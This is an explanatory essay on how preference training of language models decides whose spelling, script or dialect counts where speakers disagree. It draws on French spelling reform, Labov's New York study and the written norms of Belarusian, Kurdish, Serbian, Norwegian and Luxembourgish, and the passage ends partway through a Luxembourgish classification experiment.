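# Whose usage counts when language models are aligned to speech communities with contested norms

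## Background: contested language norms and training on human preferences

Developers train language models to write in ways that people prefer. In many languages, though, speakers disagree about which spelling, script, dialect or grammar is right, so a developer who wants a model to write correctly has to decide whose usage counts.

French spelling is a small example of a contested norm. In December 1990 the French government published a little over two thousand spelling changes, which drop some circumflex accents and hyphens and remove various exceptions. The word for August, traditionally *août*, can now also be written *aout*. The changes are optional. In its *Questions fréquentes sur les rectifications de l’orthographe*, Quebec's language authority, the Office québécois de la langue française, treats neither the old nor the new spellings as mistakes. In its 2010 reply to the Assemblée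 nationale's *Question écrite n° 69610*, the French culture ministry called the two spellings of such words equally legitimate.

Suppose a user asks an assistant, in French, to name the summer months. The request contains none of the affected words, so it gives no hint of what the user prefers, and the model has to print either *août* or *aout*. A dictionary will not settle the matter, since both are correct. Nor will a show of hands. When the Office polled 249 visitors to its website in 2018, about half reported using the new spellings at least in part and about a third avoided them by choice, while the rest did not know of them. (Visitors to a language authority's website are hardly a cross-section of French speakers, but they do show that the split is real.)

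The Office says writers may combine a new spelling of one word with the old spelling of another, but should spell each word the same way throughout a text. It also advises organisations to take a clear position on the new spellings and tell their staff. A company that builds an assistant is in much the same situation, except that its house style reaches everyone who uses the product.

### Terms from linguistics

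A *speech community* is a group of people who share a language or variety and judge one another's use of it. French speakers who argue over *aout* form one. This definition does not require members to agree, but older definitions were stricter. The linguist William Labov held that shared norms unite a speech community, where a *norm* is a shared expectation about how people ought to speak or write. Later scholars objected that members often share norms only in part. African Americans, for instance, have disagreed in public about the status of African American English (AAE), the variety of English associated with Black Americans. Only the looser definition covers communities whose members disagree about the norms themselves.

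A *variety* is any recognisable form of a language. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) defines it more exactly as a population of texts, including spoken ones, identified by who produced them, in what situation and when. An example is present-day conversational Canadian French. The word also lets linguists avoid some political arguments. Scots, for example, is a variety whether one counts it as a dialect of English or as a separate language. A *dialect* is a variety that belongs to a region or social group, such as African American English (AAE).

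Language varieties arise because people adjust their language to those they talk to most. In *Variation is the Norm*, Lutgen, Plum and colleagues (2026) describe this at several scales. A couple develops private expressions, a region develops a dialect, and the population of a state may converge on one normative way of writing. The boundary between languages depends on the criteria used. Linguists long regarded Luxembourgish as a variety of German, but Luxembourg gave it legal standing in 1984, and it is now the national language.

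The *standard variety* of a language is the one that dictionaries and grammars codify and schools teach. Standard American English (SAE) is an example, although *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig et al., 2024) notes that it is an idealisation no actual community speaks. *Belarusian* (Nazaranka, 2026) sets a stricter test: a standard variety must be codified in authoritative reference works, taught in schools, given official status, and enforced by teachers or administrators. The official written norm of Belarusian, often called Narkamaŭka, meets all four conditions. Its rival, Taraškievica, lacks official status and systematic enforcement, so *Belarusian* classes it as non-standard. *ReMova* (Pilinka, Kliujeŭ et al., 2026) describes the two as competing normative systems. Linguists speak of *parallel standards* when a language has two or more written norms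 and none is a deviation from another. Whether Belarusian has parallel standards depends on how much weight one gives to state approval.

A *script* is a set of written characters. Belarusian writers mostly use Cyrillic and occasionally the Latin alphabet. *Spelling* is the way writers compose words from those characters, as in *labour* and *labor*. *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models* (2023) traces these two spellings to Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 and Webster's of 1828, which dropped the *u*. Many speakers of South Asian languages type them in Latin letters in text messages and on social media. These languages have no established orthography in that script, so one word turns up in many forms. A developer who decided that an assistant should answer such users in Latin letters would still have to choose how to spell the words.

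### How preference training works

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large collection of text, so it learns that collection's usage. Grieve and colleagues argue that every collection of texts represents the smallest variety that covers them all, whether or not the developer knows which variety that is. Trott, in *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, gives the invented example of a collection made up of 60% Wikipedia articles, 20% news reports going back to 1987 and 20% social media posts. Different proportions would produce a model of a different English.

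Preference training comes afterwards, often as the last stage. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) outlines the best-known procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which runs roughly as follows.

1. A model drafts two answers to the same prompt. In the French case both might list the summer months, one with *août* and the other with *aout*, and they will usually differ in length, tone and content as well.
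2. Annotators, people whom the developer pays or asks to judge text, choose the answer they prefer. The developer stores the prompt with the chosen and the rejected answer. A collection of such records is called *preference data*.
3. The developer trains a *reward model* on these records. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, and a standard formula links the gap between two answers' numbers to the probability that annotators would prefer one to the other.
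4. The developer trains the *policy*, which is the language model itself, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to answers. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards answers with high scores.

In the fourth step, the reward model replaces the annotators and scores answers to prompts that none of them has read.

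The stored record contains the annotator's choice but not the reason for it. An annotator may have picked the answer with *août* because it was shorter or friendlier, or because the other answer left out a month. If the answers annotators prefer for such reasons also tend to use traditional spelling, the reward model can learn to score traditional spelling higher, even though no annotator meant to judge spelling. Mire and colleagues argue more generally that a single preference judgment cannot capture several dimensions of quality at once.

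Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The developer trains the language model directly on the preference records, so that chosen answers gain probability over rejected ones, measured against a reference copy of the model. The increase in an answer's probability relative to the reference copy can still be used as a kind of score. For disputes about usage, the change of method matters less than it might seem, since the same annotators' choices drive the training in both.

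### Where a choice of usage enters

Somebody's way of writing gains an advantage at six points along this route, often without anyone having taken a decision about language.

1. Collecting text. Developers gather what is available, and some communities publish far more online than others. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, follow American English from pretraining collections through post-training data to the text that models produce. They also examine the tokenizer, the component that cuts words into the fragments a model processes, because it may represent one region's form more compactly than another's. Small languages have a further difficulty, in that software must first recognise them. Luxembourgish resembles German and borrows heavily from French, so automatic tools have trouble telling which web pages are in it.

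2. Filtering and normalising. Before training, developers discard text they consider poor and often convert the rest to one spelling. Pilinka and colleagues do both when they prepare Belarusian text for translation models. Their pipeline applies rewriting rules, which editors of the Belarusian Wikipedia maintain, to turn common Taraškievica forms and frequent errors into official spelling. A spellchecker then counts what still fails to match, and a filter drops passages with too many mismatches. A passage in careful Taraškievica can thus go the same way as a badly misspelled one. Pilinka and colleagues have a practical reason for this: a model that learns from a mixture of norms may switch between them in the middle of a text. They also state plainly that their system covers only the official norm. Lutgen and colleagues object to normalisation in general that it presupposes a default norm,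 which some varieties do not have, and erases what a writer's choice of form conveyed about region or identity. Both points seem right. The cleaning that makes a model consistent also leaves it with little practice in the other norm.

3. Writing the annotators' instructions. A guideline that asks for the "better written" answer leaves annotators to supply their own idea of good writing, which for many will be whatever their school taught. A guideline can instead name a spelling, or tell annotators to disregard spelling altogether. It can also be prescriptive or descriptive, that is, it can ask them to apply a given rule or to report their own judgment.

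4. Recruiting annotators. French again shows why this matters. Nova Scotia has required schools to teach the new spellings since 2011, starting with the youngest classes, whereas teachers in Quebec decide for themselves whether to teach them. Annotators from Halifax and from Montreal may well bring different habits to the same pair of answers. Outsiders can rarely check who did the work, since, as Mire and colleagues note, the makers of most reward datasets disclose little about their annotators. Some preference records involve no human choice at all: the compiler pairs an answer from a strong model with one from a weaker model and counts the strong model's answer as preferred. In that case the stronger model's usage comes in with its competence.

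5. Merging the labels. Several annotators may judge the same pair. If three choose the answer with *août* and two the answer with *aout*, a majority vote leaves one label, and the reward model receives the same record that it would have received from five people in agreement.

6. Choosing an output default. A developer can fix a regional setting, instruct the model to follow the user's spelling, or do nothing. Nayeem and Rafiei observe that ChatGPT and Claude offer "English (US)" as a primary English setting. Where the developer does nothing the model still has a default, which the other five decisions have produced between them.

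The choice of training text limits what annotators can change later, because they can only choose between drafts the model produces. If a developer has removed nearly all Taraškievica from that text, the model will rarely produce drafts in it, so recruiting annotators who prefer Taraškievica will change little.

### Why a model cannot abstain

Annotators in preference training disagree about many subjects besides language, including politics, religion and what counts as rude. On a contested political question, an assistant can decline to take a side, or set out the main positions and leave the judgment to the user. It cannot stay neutral on contested language norms in the same way, because every answer, even one that declines to choose, has to use some script, spelling and grammar.

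A model could partly avoid the problem in several ways. It could leave out the disputed word, which would often work in French, since the Office estimates that the 1990 changes affect about one word per page. It could print both forms, though this becomes tiresome when repeated. It could ask the user, though the question itself would have to be written in one form or another. None of these options helps much when the dispute is over a script or a dialect, because nearly every sentence then shows which side the writer has taken. Copying the user's usage is more promising, but it is still a decision about the target, and it requires a message that reveals a preference, which the question about the summer months did not. Alternating at random would treat both camps equally but would go against the Office's advice to keep each word in one form throughout a text.

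A model can write in one form and stay neutral about which is correct. It can use *août*, leave a user's *aout* uncorrected, and explain when asked that both are acceptable. Readers may still take the choice of form as a statement. Nazaranka describes how the name Narkamaŭka took on evaluative connotations, with some scholars presenting the official norm as "Russified". A Belarusian reader who shares that view may not see an answer in official spelling as neutral.

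Grieve and colleagues stress that alignment involves deciding where to guide a system as well as how. They recommend making the training text more representative by balancing it across a society's dialects and situations of use, and giving extra weight to particular groups where society wants this. A model trained on such text should handle more varieties well, but it would still have to pick one for each answer, and the proportions in the text do not determine which one a given user should get.

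The developer must therefore still decide what the model should write in a given situation when the community disagrees (the target behaviour), and how disagreement among annotators should enter the reward. Settling one does not settle the other. A developer may decide that the model should follow each user's spelling and still not know how to use thousands of stored choices in which annotators favoured their own. Conversely, even if a reward model recorded exactly that three annotators in five prefer *août*, the developer would still have to decide which spelling the policy should produce.

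## What could make a usage correct: authority, frequency or speakers' own judgment

A developer choosing between two forms cannot tell from the grammar of the language which one is correct. Most educated English speakers hear *I seen it* as a mistake, and some will explain that *seen* is a participle and cannot serve as a past tense. According to the sociolinguist James Milroy in *The Ideology of the Standard Language* (2007), people supply this explanation after they have already judged the sentence wrong. *I saw it* is correct because it became the standard form, and if the standard variety had settled on *seen*, *I seen it* would be correct. The arbitrariness is even plainer in spelling, where Samuel Johnson's dictionary accepted both *soap* and *sope*, and *sope* could equally have become the standard.

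If nothing in the language makes a form correct, something about people must. The candidates are what a codifying body prescribes, what speakers mostly do, and what speakers say is right. All three give the same result for *soap*, which is why nobody argues about it, but they can also each give a different result.

### An invented case

Suppose a word has three spellings, A, B and C. A survey finds that 70% of speakers write A, but 80% of those surveyed say B is correct. The national academy prescribes C.

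The two percentages add up to 150, so at least 50% of speakers must both write A and say that B is correct. No more than 30% can be writing C, and no more than 20% can think it right. Each standard gives the developer a different target:

| Standard of correctness | What the developer consults | Resulting target |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The academy's dictionary | C |
| Frequency | A count of the spellings people use | A |
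| Speakers' judgment | A survey of which spelling people call correct | B |

The choice of standard also affects the training data, because it changes what annotators are asked to do even though their habits and opinions stay the same. A developer who defers to the academy can convert every A and B in the training text to C and tell annotators to mark anything else as an error. A developer who follows frequency would leave the text alone and ask annotators which answer looks more like what they would write themselves. A developer who follows judgment would ask the same annotators which answer is correct, and about four in five would pick B. The first instruction is prescriptive, and the other two are descriptive.

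### What a codifying body lays down

A codifying body is an academy, ministry or publisher that writes down which forms belong to the standard variety. The main reason to defer to one is uniformity. Milroy compares standard languages with weights, measures and electrical plugs, which need to match but whose particular design hardly matters to people. People understand a standard variety over a much wider area than a local dialect, and contracts and official documents need wording that everyone reads alike. A published rule also helps developers because anyone can look up C and test a model's output against it, whereas the evidence for A and B comes from surveys that somebody would have to repeat as habits change.

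Haugen (1966), in *Dialect, Language, Nation*, divided the making of a standard language into four steps. In *selection*, a community chooses a model for the norm, such as the dialect of its capital. *Codification* fixes the form of the language, ideally with one spelling for every word and one word for every meaning. *Elaboration* extends the language to science, government and the other needs of a complex society. In *acceptance*, people adopt the result. Selection and acceptance are social steps, while codification and elaboration change the language itself. An academy's dictionary belongs to codification, but its authority depends on how the norm was selected and whether people accept it.

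According to Haugen, choosing one group's vernacular as the norm gives its speakers prestige and a head start in the competition for power and position. If there is already an elite, its variety is almost always chosen, but if several groups have equal standing, those whose varieties are passed over will resist. Milroy, however, notes that aristocratic speech tends to be old-fashioned and has little influence, and that the standard seems to come mostly from people whose work depends on communicating widely, such as lawyers, journalists and business people. On either account, the academy prescribes for everybody a form that some people grew up with and others have to learn.

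Standardisation can do serious harm. Milroy and Milroy's *Authority in Language*, a textbook on prescription and standardisation, lists discrimination against low-status and ethnic minority speakers among its social consequences. *Linguistic Prescriptivism*, by the philosophers Barber and Stainton (2021), gives a smaller example. British spelling distinguishes the noun *practice* from the verb *practise*. The distinction is redundant, since the word's position in the sentence shows which it is and Americans manage with a single spelling, yet a writer who gets it wrong may lose marks or a job. The argument from plugs and measures supports having some common rule, but it gives much less support to this particular one.

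Authorities can also have trouble getting speakers to accept their rules. Haugen holds that a standard without users counts as dead, although a small and influential group may be enough. The Académie française has driven out some English borrowings and failed with others. French speakers in North America say *la fin de semaine*, as Barber and Stainton note, but in Europe the standard expression is *le week-end*. In Luxembourg, a state centre oversees an official dictionary and spelling, last updated in 2019. However, schools do not teach Luxembourgish systematically, so the population knows little about the official rules, according to Lutgen and colleagues. A model trained to follow those rules would write a Luxembourgish that most of its readers could not reliably produce, though they might not mind.

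In the invented case, the academy has codified C, but few people use it or think it right, so on Haugen's account C is still closer to a proposal than a standard. The academy could answer that acceptance takes time and that a widely used assistant would speed it up. A developer could coherently have its assistant use C for that reason, but it would then be promoting C and could hardly claim to be reporting the community's norms.

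Sometimes authority gives no single answer. The French bodies accept both *août* and *aout*. Barber and Stainton remark that British usage guides treat the difference between *shall* and *will* as important but define it differently.

### What speakers mostly do

Frequency is the natural standard for anyone who thinks a language belongs to its speakers. It also protects them from invented rules. In a style guide for students, the philosopher Michael Dummett called it incorrect to write that an economy "is growing at 20% a year". Barber and Stainton have yet to find a native speaker who agrees. In the seventeenth century John Dryden decided, possibly by analogy with Latin, that ending a clause with a preposition was an error, and he faulted both Ben Jonson and himself for doing it. If the best writers of a language ignore a rule and ordinary speakers have never heard of it, it is hard to see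 in what sense it is a rule of that language.

Haugen describes a version of this standard for people who are building a new norm out of several dialects. They can combine the most widely used forms, which Haugen calls the statistical procedure, reconstruct a common ancestor of the dialects, or follow the language of older writings. Haugen warns that these procedures may easily clash. Reformers choose the statistical procedure because they hope widely used forms will win acceptance most easily. One can accept that prediction about which norm will succeed without believing that frequency makes a form correct.

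Pretraining fits a language model to the frequencies in its text, but this standard concerns what speakers do, and some people publish more than others. In the invented case, suppose that each of the 30% who do not write A publishes three times as much as each person who does. Then A, the spelling of 70% of speakers, appears in only about 44% of the text. The gap between languages is larger still. Smith and colleagues cite estimates that 60% of internet content is in English, while 17% of the world's people speak it. To follow what speakers do, a developer would have to reweight the text by speaker, which requires knowing who wrote it.

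Even an accurate count of usage doesn't settle what a model should write. If 70% of texts use spelling A, the model could always write A, or it could write A in 70% of its texts and the other spellings in the rest. Both policies follow usage in some sense. Always writing A removes the minority spellings from the model's output, while matching the proportions keeps them but gives each user a spelling at random.

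Most speakers can arguably be wrong about what a word means. Many people confuse *libel* with *slander*, and Barber and Stainton mention the view, associated with the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, that experts or a word's causal history can determine what it refers to, however most speakers use it. A model that gives legal information should therefore use these two words as lawyers do. The argument does not extend to spelling or pronunciation, where there is nothing independent of usage for experts to be right about.

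A more damaging problem is that people often do not regard the form they usually use as the correct one. This is true of at least half the speakers in the invented case. The best-known evidence that real speakers can be in this position comes from New York.

### What speakers say is right

Labov (1972), in *The Social Stratification of (r) in New York City Department Stores*, studied whether New Yorkers pronounced the *r* in words such as *car* and *fourth*, which many of them dropped. He expected the pronunciation to follow social rank even within a single occupation. In November 1962 he visited three Manhattan stores, which he ranked by price and prestige: Saks Fifth Avenue at the top, Macy's in the middle and S. Klein at the bottom. In each store he asked staff where to find a department he knew was on the fourth floor. When they answered "fourth floor", he leaned forward as if he had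 not heard, and they usually repeated it more carefully. He then walked out of sight and wrote down whether he had heard an *r*. In about six and a half hours he collected answers from 264 people, none of whom knew their speech was being studied.

At Saks 62% of employees pronounced the *r* in some or all of the recorded words, compared with 51% at Macy's and 20% at Klein. When employees repeated their answer, the share who pronounced the *r* in *floor* rose from 44% to 61% at Macy's and from 8% to 18% at Klein, but only from 63% to 64% at Saks. Labov concluded that most Macy's employees aimed to pronounce the *r*, even though they more often dropped it.

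The Macy's evidence has a few weaknesses. Labov took his notes from memory and knew what he hoped to find. He did not consistently ask for repetition on the store's ground floor. At Macy's, the *r* also became more common on repetition in *floor* but not in *fourth*. The broader findings are better supported. A separate survey of the Lower East Side, with a random sample and tape-recorded interviews, found the same pattern by class and age. Fowler in 1986 and Mather in 2009 reinvestigated the department-store findings, and Guy's *Saks vs. Macys* treats their studies and Labov's department-store study together as a record of change in real time.

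The argument for relying on speakers' judgment is that correctness is a matter of how people think they ought to speak, so one should ask them. This standard allows for ideals that people do not always live up to. It also suits an assistant, whose written answers resemble the careful second reply at Macy's more than the casual first one.

Labov takes the same view of norms in defining a speech community. In the passage that Davies (2005) quotes, "participation in a set of shared norms" unites a community more than any marked agreement in usage does. Researchers can observe those norms in people's open evaluations of speech and in regular patterns of variation. The staff of Saks and Klein speak differently, but on this definition they belong to the same community because both use more *r* when they speak carefully. If every community were like this, the developer could find the shared norm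 and train the model on it.

But people can agree on which form sounds prestigious and still disagree on whether they ought to use it. A clerk at Klein may know that *r* impresses customers and think that colleagues who use it are pretentious. Milroy and Milroy proposed a model that allows for this, with consensus at the small scale, within networks of people who deal with one another, and conflict at the large scale, between social classes. A city can then contain several sets of norms, each upheld by a different group, and a survey that reports one majority opinion for the whole city will hide them.

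Labov's data show some conflict of this kind. Before the Second World War, New York schools taught that the correct pronunciation of *car* had no *r* and that sounding it was provincial. By the 1960s, younger high-status speakers had adopted the *r*. Many older upper-middle-class New Yorkers kept the norm they had learned, while middle-aged lower-middle-class speakers adopted the new one. New Yorkers therefore disagreed about which pronunciation was the careful one, and the older view had come from an earlier authority, the schools. The 80% who call B correct in the invented case may likewise be repeating what a teacher told them. Their judgment is still theirs, but if an earlier academy produced it, it is weaker evidence against the academy than it looks.

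Defining communities by agreement also risks hiding disagreement. Rampton's *Speech Community and Beyond* describes how much sociolinguistic work assumed consensus within each community and placed conflict between communities. A developer could accidentally do the same by ruling that the 20% who reject B belong to some other community, which would leave B with unanimous support. The boundaries also vary by feature, since people who share a norm for *r* may not share one for something else. The linguist Richard Hudson, whom Wardhaugh quotes, called the search for the true boundaries of a speech community "a wild goose chase". The developer therefore has to decide who belongs to the community before anyone can count judgments.

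### Whether following usage avoids the choice

Descriptive linguists report how people speak without telling them how they should. A developer who follows usage to stay out of language disputes does not gain the same neutrality. A further premise, such as "the model should write as most speakers do", is needed to get from "70% of speakers write A" to "the model should write A". No count can establish that premise, and supporters of B and C can reject it while accepting the survey in full.

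Linguists argued about this long before language models. Deborah Cameron's book *Verbal Hygiene*, first published in 1995, is about the urge to improve or clean up language. Wegner's *Verbal Hygiene* quotes Cameron's description of this urge as part of "a single (and normative) activity". LINGUIST List's *Discourse Analysis; Sociolinguistics*, a review of the 2012 edition, reports that Cameron regards the linguists' motto "leave your language alone" as ideological too. Barber and Stainton point out that the motto, the title of a 1950 book by Robert Hall, is itself an imperative. Saying that people may split infinitives is as normative as saying that they may not. Barber and Stainton propose the term *language norming* for any attempt to evaluate language use on normative grounds, which would include a reward that favours one usage over another.

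This conclusion is limited to the model. The developer has to prescribe a form for it, but need not prescribe one for speakers. Making a model write A doesn't forbid anyone to write B, just as a newspaper's house style doesn't bind its readers. Still, the model's output becomes part of the usage that the developer set out to follow. Suppose that the model produces a fifth of all new text and always writes A, while people keep their habits and publish equal amounts. The share of A then rises from 70% to 76%, whereas merely counting spellings would not have changed it.

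A developer could accept that all varieties of English are equal and still not know what a model should write. Smith and colleagues hold that no way of using English is correct or incorrect, but they find possible harms in a model that defaults to the standard variety, in one that imitates other varieties and in one that refuses to imitate them.

Descriptivists can best reply that some choice is unavoidable, but following usage imposes least. If the model writes A, 30% of speakers meet a spelling they do not use. If it writes B or C, at least 70% do. Nobody has to defer to an academy or to a neighbour's opinion of good spelling, and the developer needs no theory of what language ought to be.

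This works if imposing on people means departing from their habits. If it means giving them text they consider wrong, the result reverses, because A does that to at least 80% of speakers and B to only 20%. The principle of least imposition therefore cannot settle the choice between A and B until someone decides whether habits or convictions count. It also gives every departure equal weight, although a minority whose spelling marks their identity may mind far more than a majority that has never thought about spelling.

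Another objection to the hands-off view, from Barber and Stainton, is that, applied without exception, it would rule out laws that protect minority languages. They cite Quebec's Law 101, which sent immigrants' children to French-medium schools and required French on commercial signs, and softer measures for Welsh, Irish and Scottish Gaelic. This objection will not persuade someone who opposes all such laws, and it does not apply to a descriptivist who treats usage as a default that other reasons can override.

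The reply seems sound in that weaker form. Barber and Stainton argue similarly for common standards. They say that people need a standard and that current practice is the natural default, so one should respect current practice, other things being equal. For a spelling that nobody cares about, that is reason enough to write what most people write. The argument is weaker where a community has several established practices, and weaker still where, as with A, at least half of all speakers write a form they would call incorrect.

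## Scripts and spellings: languages with several written norms

A community usually ends up with several established ways of writing when more than one group could set a norm and none could impose its own on the rest. Borders are a common cause. Most Kurdish speakers live in Turkey, Syria, Iraq and Iran, and their written norms developed under different states. Norway has two written norms within one country. Educated Norwegians wrote Danish during the long union with Denmark, which ended in 1814. Some reformers then gradually adapted written Danish to Norwegian speech, which led to Bokmål, while the linguist Ivar Aasen built a new written language out of rural dialects, which led to Nynorsk. In Haugen's terms, Norway went through selection twice, and both norms gained enough users to survive.

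A state can also change the alphabet partway through people's lives. Uzbekistan adopted Latin letters in 1993, when everyone who had finished school had learned Cyrillic. *TUMLU* (2025), a benchmark of exam questions in Turkic languages, counts Uzbek among the languages that still actively use both alphabets.

Readers learn something about a writer from the script alone. In Uzbek, the script may hint at the writer's age. Hindi and Urdu speakers can hold an ordinary conversation with each other, but many South Asians associate the Devanagari script of Hindi with Hindus and the Perso-Arabic script of Urdu with Muslims. In Kurdish, the script often shows which state the writer grew up in. An assistant that answers in one of these scripts sends the same signals, whether or not its developer considered them.

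### Four languages and their legal positions

**Kurdish** has many written forms, which Asadpour (2026) describes in *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages*. Central Kurdish, or Sorani, has about 8 million speakers and is written in a modified Arabic script. Speakers of Northern Kurdish, or Kurmanji, use the Latin-based Hawar alphabet in Turkey and Syria and Arabic letters in Iraq. Kurds in the former Soviet republics have historically used Cyrillic. Asadpour calls these parallel standards because different communities maintain them under different states and no institution has the authority to rank them. Some of these standards differ in language variety as well as script, so putting a Sorani text into Latin letters does not turn it into Kurmanji.

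The legal status of Kurdish differs by country. Iraq's 2005 constitution makes Kurdish an official language alongside Arabic, but doesn't specify a variety or script. Turkey's constitution recognises only Turkish. Iran's makes Persian official and allows regional languages in the press and in the teaching of their literature. Syria changed its position in 2026, and its schools were due to start official Kurdish teaching in the 2026–27 school year (Alawi 2026, *El idioma kurdo se enseña por primera vez en las escuelas sirias*). Qereman (2026) reports in *Syrian Kurds aim to preserve Kurdish schooling as Damascus reasserts authority* that Syrian Kurds welcomed a decree letting schools teach some subjects in Kurdish, but had wanted the whole curriculum taught in the language.

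Serbian is one standard language with two alphabets. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) describes Cyrillic and Latin as nearly equal in everyday use, but Serbia's 2006 constitution puts only Cyrillic in official use and leaves other scripts to ordinary legislation. A developer who defers to authority would therefore use Cyrillic, but frequency of use offers hardly any guidance.

Software can convert Serbian text between the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets with very few errors, since the letters correspond almost one to one. The exceptions come from Latin letter pairs such as *nj*, which usually stands for the single Cyrillic letter *њ* but in *injekcija* (injection) stands for two letters, *нј*. A developer can store all Serbian text in one alphabet and print it in either, so choosing an alphabet for the answers does not require discarding training data written in the other.

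The choice of alphabet can be political even when converting between the two is easy. Montenegro's constitution already gives both alphabets equal standing, yet in late November 2026 the party Democratic Montenegro presented two language bills, which are still proposals. According to Ilić's *Srpski jezik kao službeni u Evropskoj uniji* (2026), they would have Serbian and Montenegrin represented equally in European Union institutions. НСПМ's *РТЦГ*, a news item on a Serbian political website, adds that they would make Cyrillic equal in public use. As with the two Belarusian norms, some readers may take an assistant's choice of alphabet as a political statement.

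**Norwegian** has two official written norms, Bokmål and Nynorsk, which use the same alphabet. *NorEval* (2025), a benchmark for Norwegian language models, reports that 10–15% of the population uses Nynorsk, mainly in the west, but that the law requires at least 25% of written public service information to be in Nynorsk. The norms differ in pronouns, endings and vocabulary, so converting one into the other is closer to translation than to swapping letters. For example, a request for a brief summary of a text begins *Gi et kortfattet sammendrag* in Bokmål and *Gje eit kortfatta samandrag* in Nynorsk.

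The two norms also overlap enough that tools for sorting training text confuse them. In *OpenLID-v3* (2026), a native speaker rechecked samples labelled Nynorsk and found that 40% were valid in both norms or only in Bokmål. Many were menu items and other scraps from web pages. *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025) found a similar mixture in two widely used collections of recorded speech. In the one labelled Nynorsk, 8.1% of sentences were Bokmål, and in the one labelled Bokmål, 8.8% were Nynorsk. In evaluation, a speech recogniser that correctly writes the Bokmål *jeg* for "I" is marked wrong if the reference transcript has the Nynorsk *eg*. Substitution errors rose by 25 percentage points when the test data were in Nynorsk.

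Most recent models seem to handle questions in Bokmål and Nynorsk about equally well. *norregel* (2026) tested several models in both norms with questions about figures in Norwegian law. Across 7,040 pairs of answers, accuracy was 0.4 percentage points lower in Nynorsk, but the uncertainty (from 1.1 points lower to 0.3 higher) was too large to establish a difference. Two models did perform worse in Nynorsk. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11 questions right only in Bokmål and none only in Nynorsk, while the smaller NB-Llama 8B got 59 right only in Bokmål and 18 only in Nynorsk.

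**Luxembourgish** has a single official spelling and no rival backed by another authority, so the conflict is between the official spelling and what people write. Since a constitutional reform in 2023 it has been the national language, with French and German also official. Lutgen and colleagues report that legislation is in French and that children learn to read and write in German or, lately, French. The roughly 400,000 speakers of Luxembourgish have written it much more over the past 25 years, mostly without being taught how to spell it. A developer who treated every departure from the official spelling as a mistake would penalize most of what Luxembourgers write in the language.

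### How a conversion tool settles disputes in Kurdish

Asadpour's review shows how a dispute over writing can be settled in software before anyone judges an output. It concerns three computer voices for Central Kurdish, which Mohammadamini, Shamsi and Tahon released in 2026 with 35 hours of transcribed speech. They started from a speech model that other developers had trained on Chinese and English. Its symbol set lacked many Kurdish letters, so they used an existing tool, AsoSoft, to convert the Kurdish text into symbols for sounds.

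The script of Central Kurdish does not show the short vowel /i/, and writers have argued for decades over how to treat this vowel and two of the letters. The conversion tool inserts the vowel wherever its rules place it and treats each of the two letters the same way every time. If a word has several accepted pronunciations, the tool keeps only the first on its list. An earlier clean-up step replaces one *r* letter with another at the start of every word. This is a recognised convention and right for most words, but the step makes no exception for loanwords or for speakers who do not pronounce them that way.

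Asadpour does not call any of these choices errors, but objects that they favor one side where communities have not agreed, through default settings that neither the published paper nor the download page discusses. The choices are also hard to undo, because the dropped pronunciations never reach the training data and no later instruction to the model can bring them back. Annotators who compared two recordings from the finished system would hear the effects of the same choices in both.

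The evaluation was unlikely to reveal the problem either. The developers measured intelligibility by counting the differences between a speech recogniser's transcript and the original text. The same recogniser had produced the first draft of the training transcripts. If a voice always reads an ambiguous vowel one way and the recogniser has the same bias, the score stays the same. Eighty-eight listeners also rated the voices, but the release does not record which varieties they speak.

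The developers had good reasons to start from a large existing model. It let them build a voice from about eleven hours of recordings, and no Kurdish variety has enough data to train a comparable model from scratch. English systems involve thousands of similar decisions, but in Asadpour's view the difference is that English has dictionaries and dialect surveys to check them against. The licence makes correction even harder. The owners of the audiobooks used for training allowed no modified versions, so a developer who hears a wrong vowel can fix it privately but cannot publish the fix.

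Asadpour examined the code and documents but did not assess the sound, so the review shows where the decisions happen but not how many Kurdish listeners would mind them. The decisions also concern pronunciation, while a written assistant has to choose spellings. Text systems contain the same kind of step, though. The Belarusian pipeline, for example, rewrites Taraškievica into official spelling.

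### What spelling variation does to a Luxembourgish classifier

The usual argument for such clean-up is that models work better on uniform text. Lutgen and colleagues tested this on seven classification tasks in Luxembourgish (their introduction mentions eight, but they report seven). The tasks were recognising the intent of a bank customer's message, labelling topics, tagging parts of speech, finding names, judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying sentiment, and predicting whether moderators had published or archived a reader's comment.

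They made two versions of each dataset. Five datasets were in official spelling, and an algorithm "destandardised" them by replacing words with variants that users had typed into a Luxembourgish spellchecking website, in proportion to how common each variant was. This changed between 64% and 83% of the words. The sentiment and moderation data came from online comments, so an automatic normaliser moved that text towards the official spelling instead, changing only about 28% of the words.

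Lutgen and colleagues then trained two models, the Luxembourgish LuxemBERT and the multilingual mBERT, on the standard version, the non-standard version, or both, and repeated each run five times. The table gives the models' scores on three tasks as weighted F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines how many cases a model finds with how many of its labels are right. The first number in each cell is for test text in standard spelling, and the second is for non-standard spelling.

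| Task and model | Trained on standard | Trained on non-standard | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer intent, LuxemBERT | 58.0 / 46.5 | 44.9 / 47.7 | 68.6 / 65.8 |
| Customer intent, mBERT | 26.7 / 21.9 | 13.4 / 19.1 | 45.4 / 46.5 |
| Parts of speech, LuxemBERT | 87.5 / 75.7 | 86.9 / 83.0 | 87.6 / 83.0 |
| Parts of speech, mBERT | 85.0 / 67.7 | 84.6 / 81.4 | 85.1 / 80.8 |
| Comment moderation, LuxemBERT | 64.4 / 64.1 | 63.1 / 64.0 | 64.3 / 64.5 |
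| Comment moderation, mBERT | 55.3 / 55.4 | 59.4 / 60.5 | 60.4 / 60.7 |

A model trained only on official spelling does much worse on non-standard spelling. LuxemBERT loses 11.5 points when identifying customer intent, and mBERT loses more than 17 when tagging parts of speech. Training on both spellings removes most of the loss, and for customer intent it also raises the score on standard text by over 10 points. In topic labelling, LuxemBERT's score on standard text rose from 61.8 after training on non-standard spelling alone to 81.2 after training on both.

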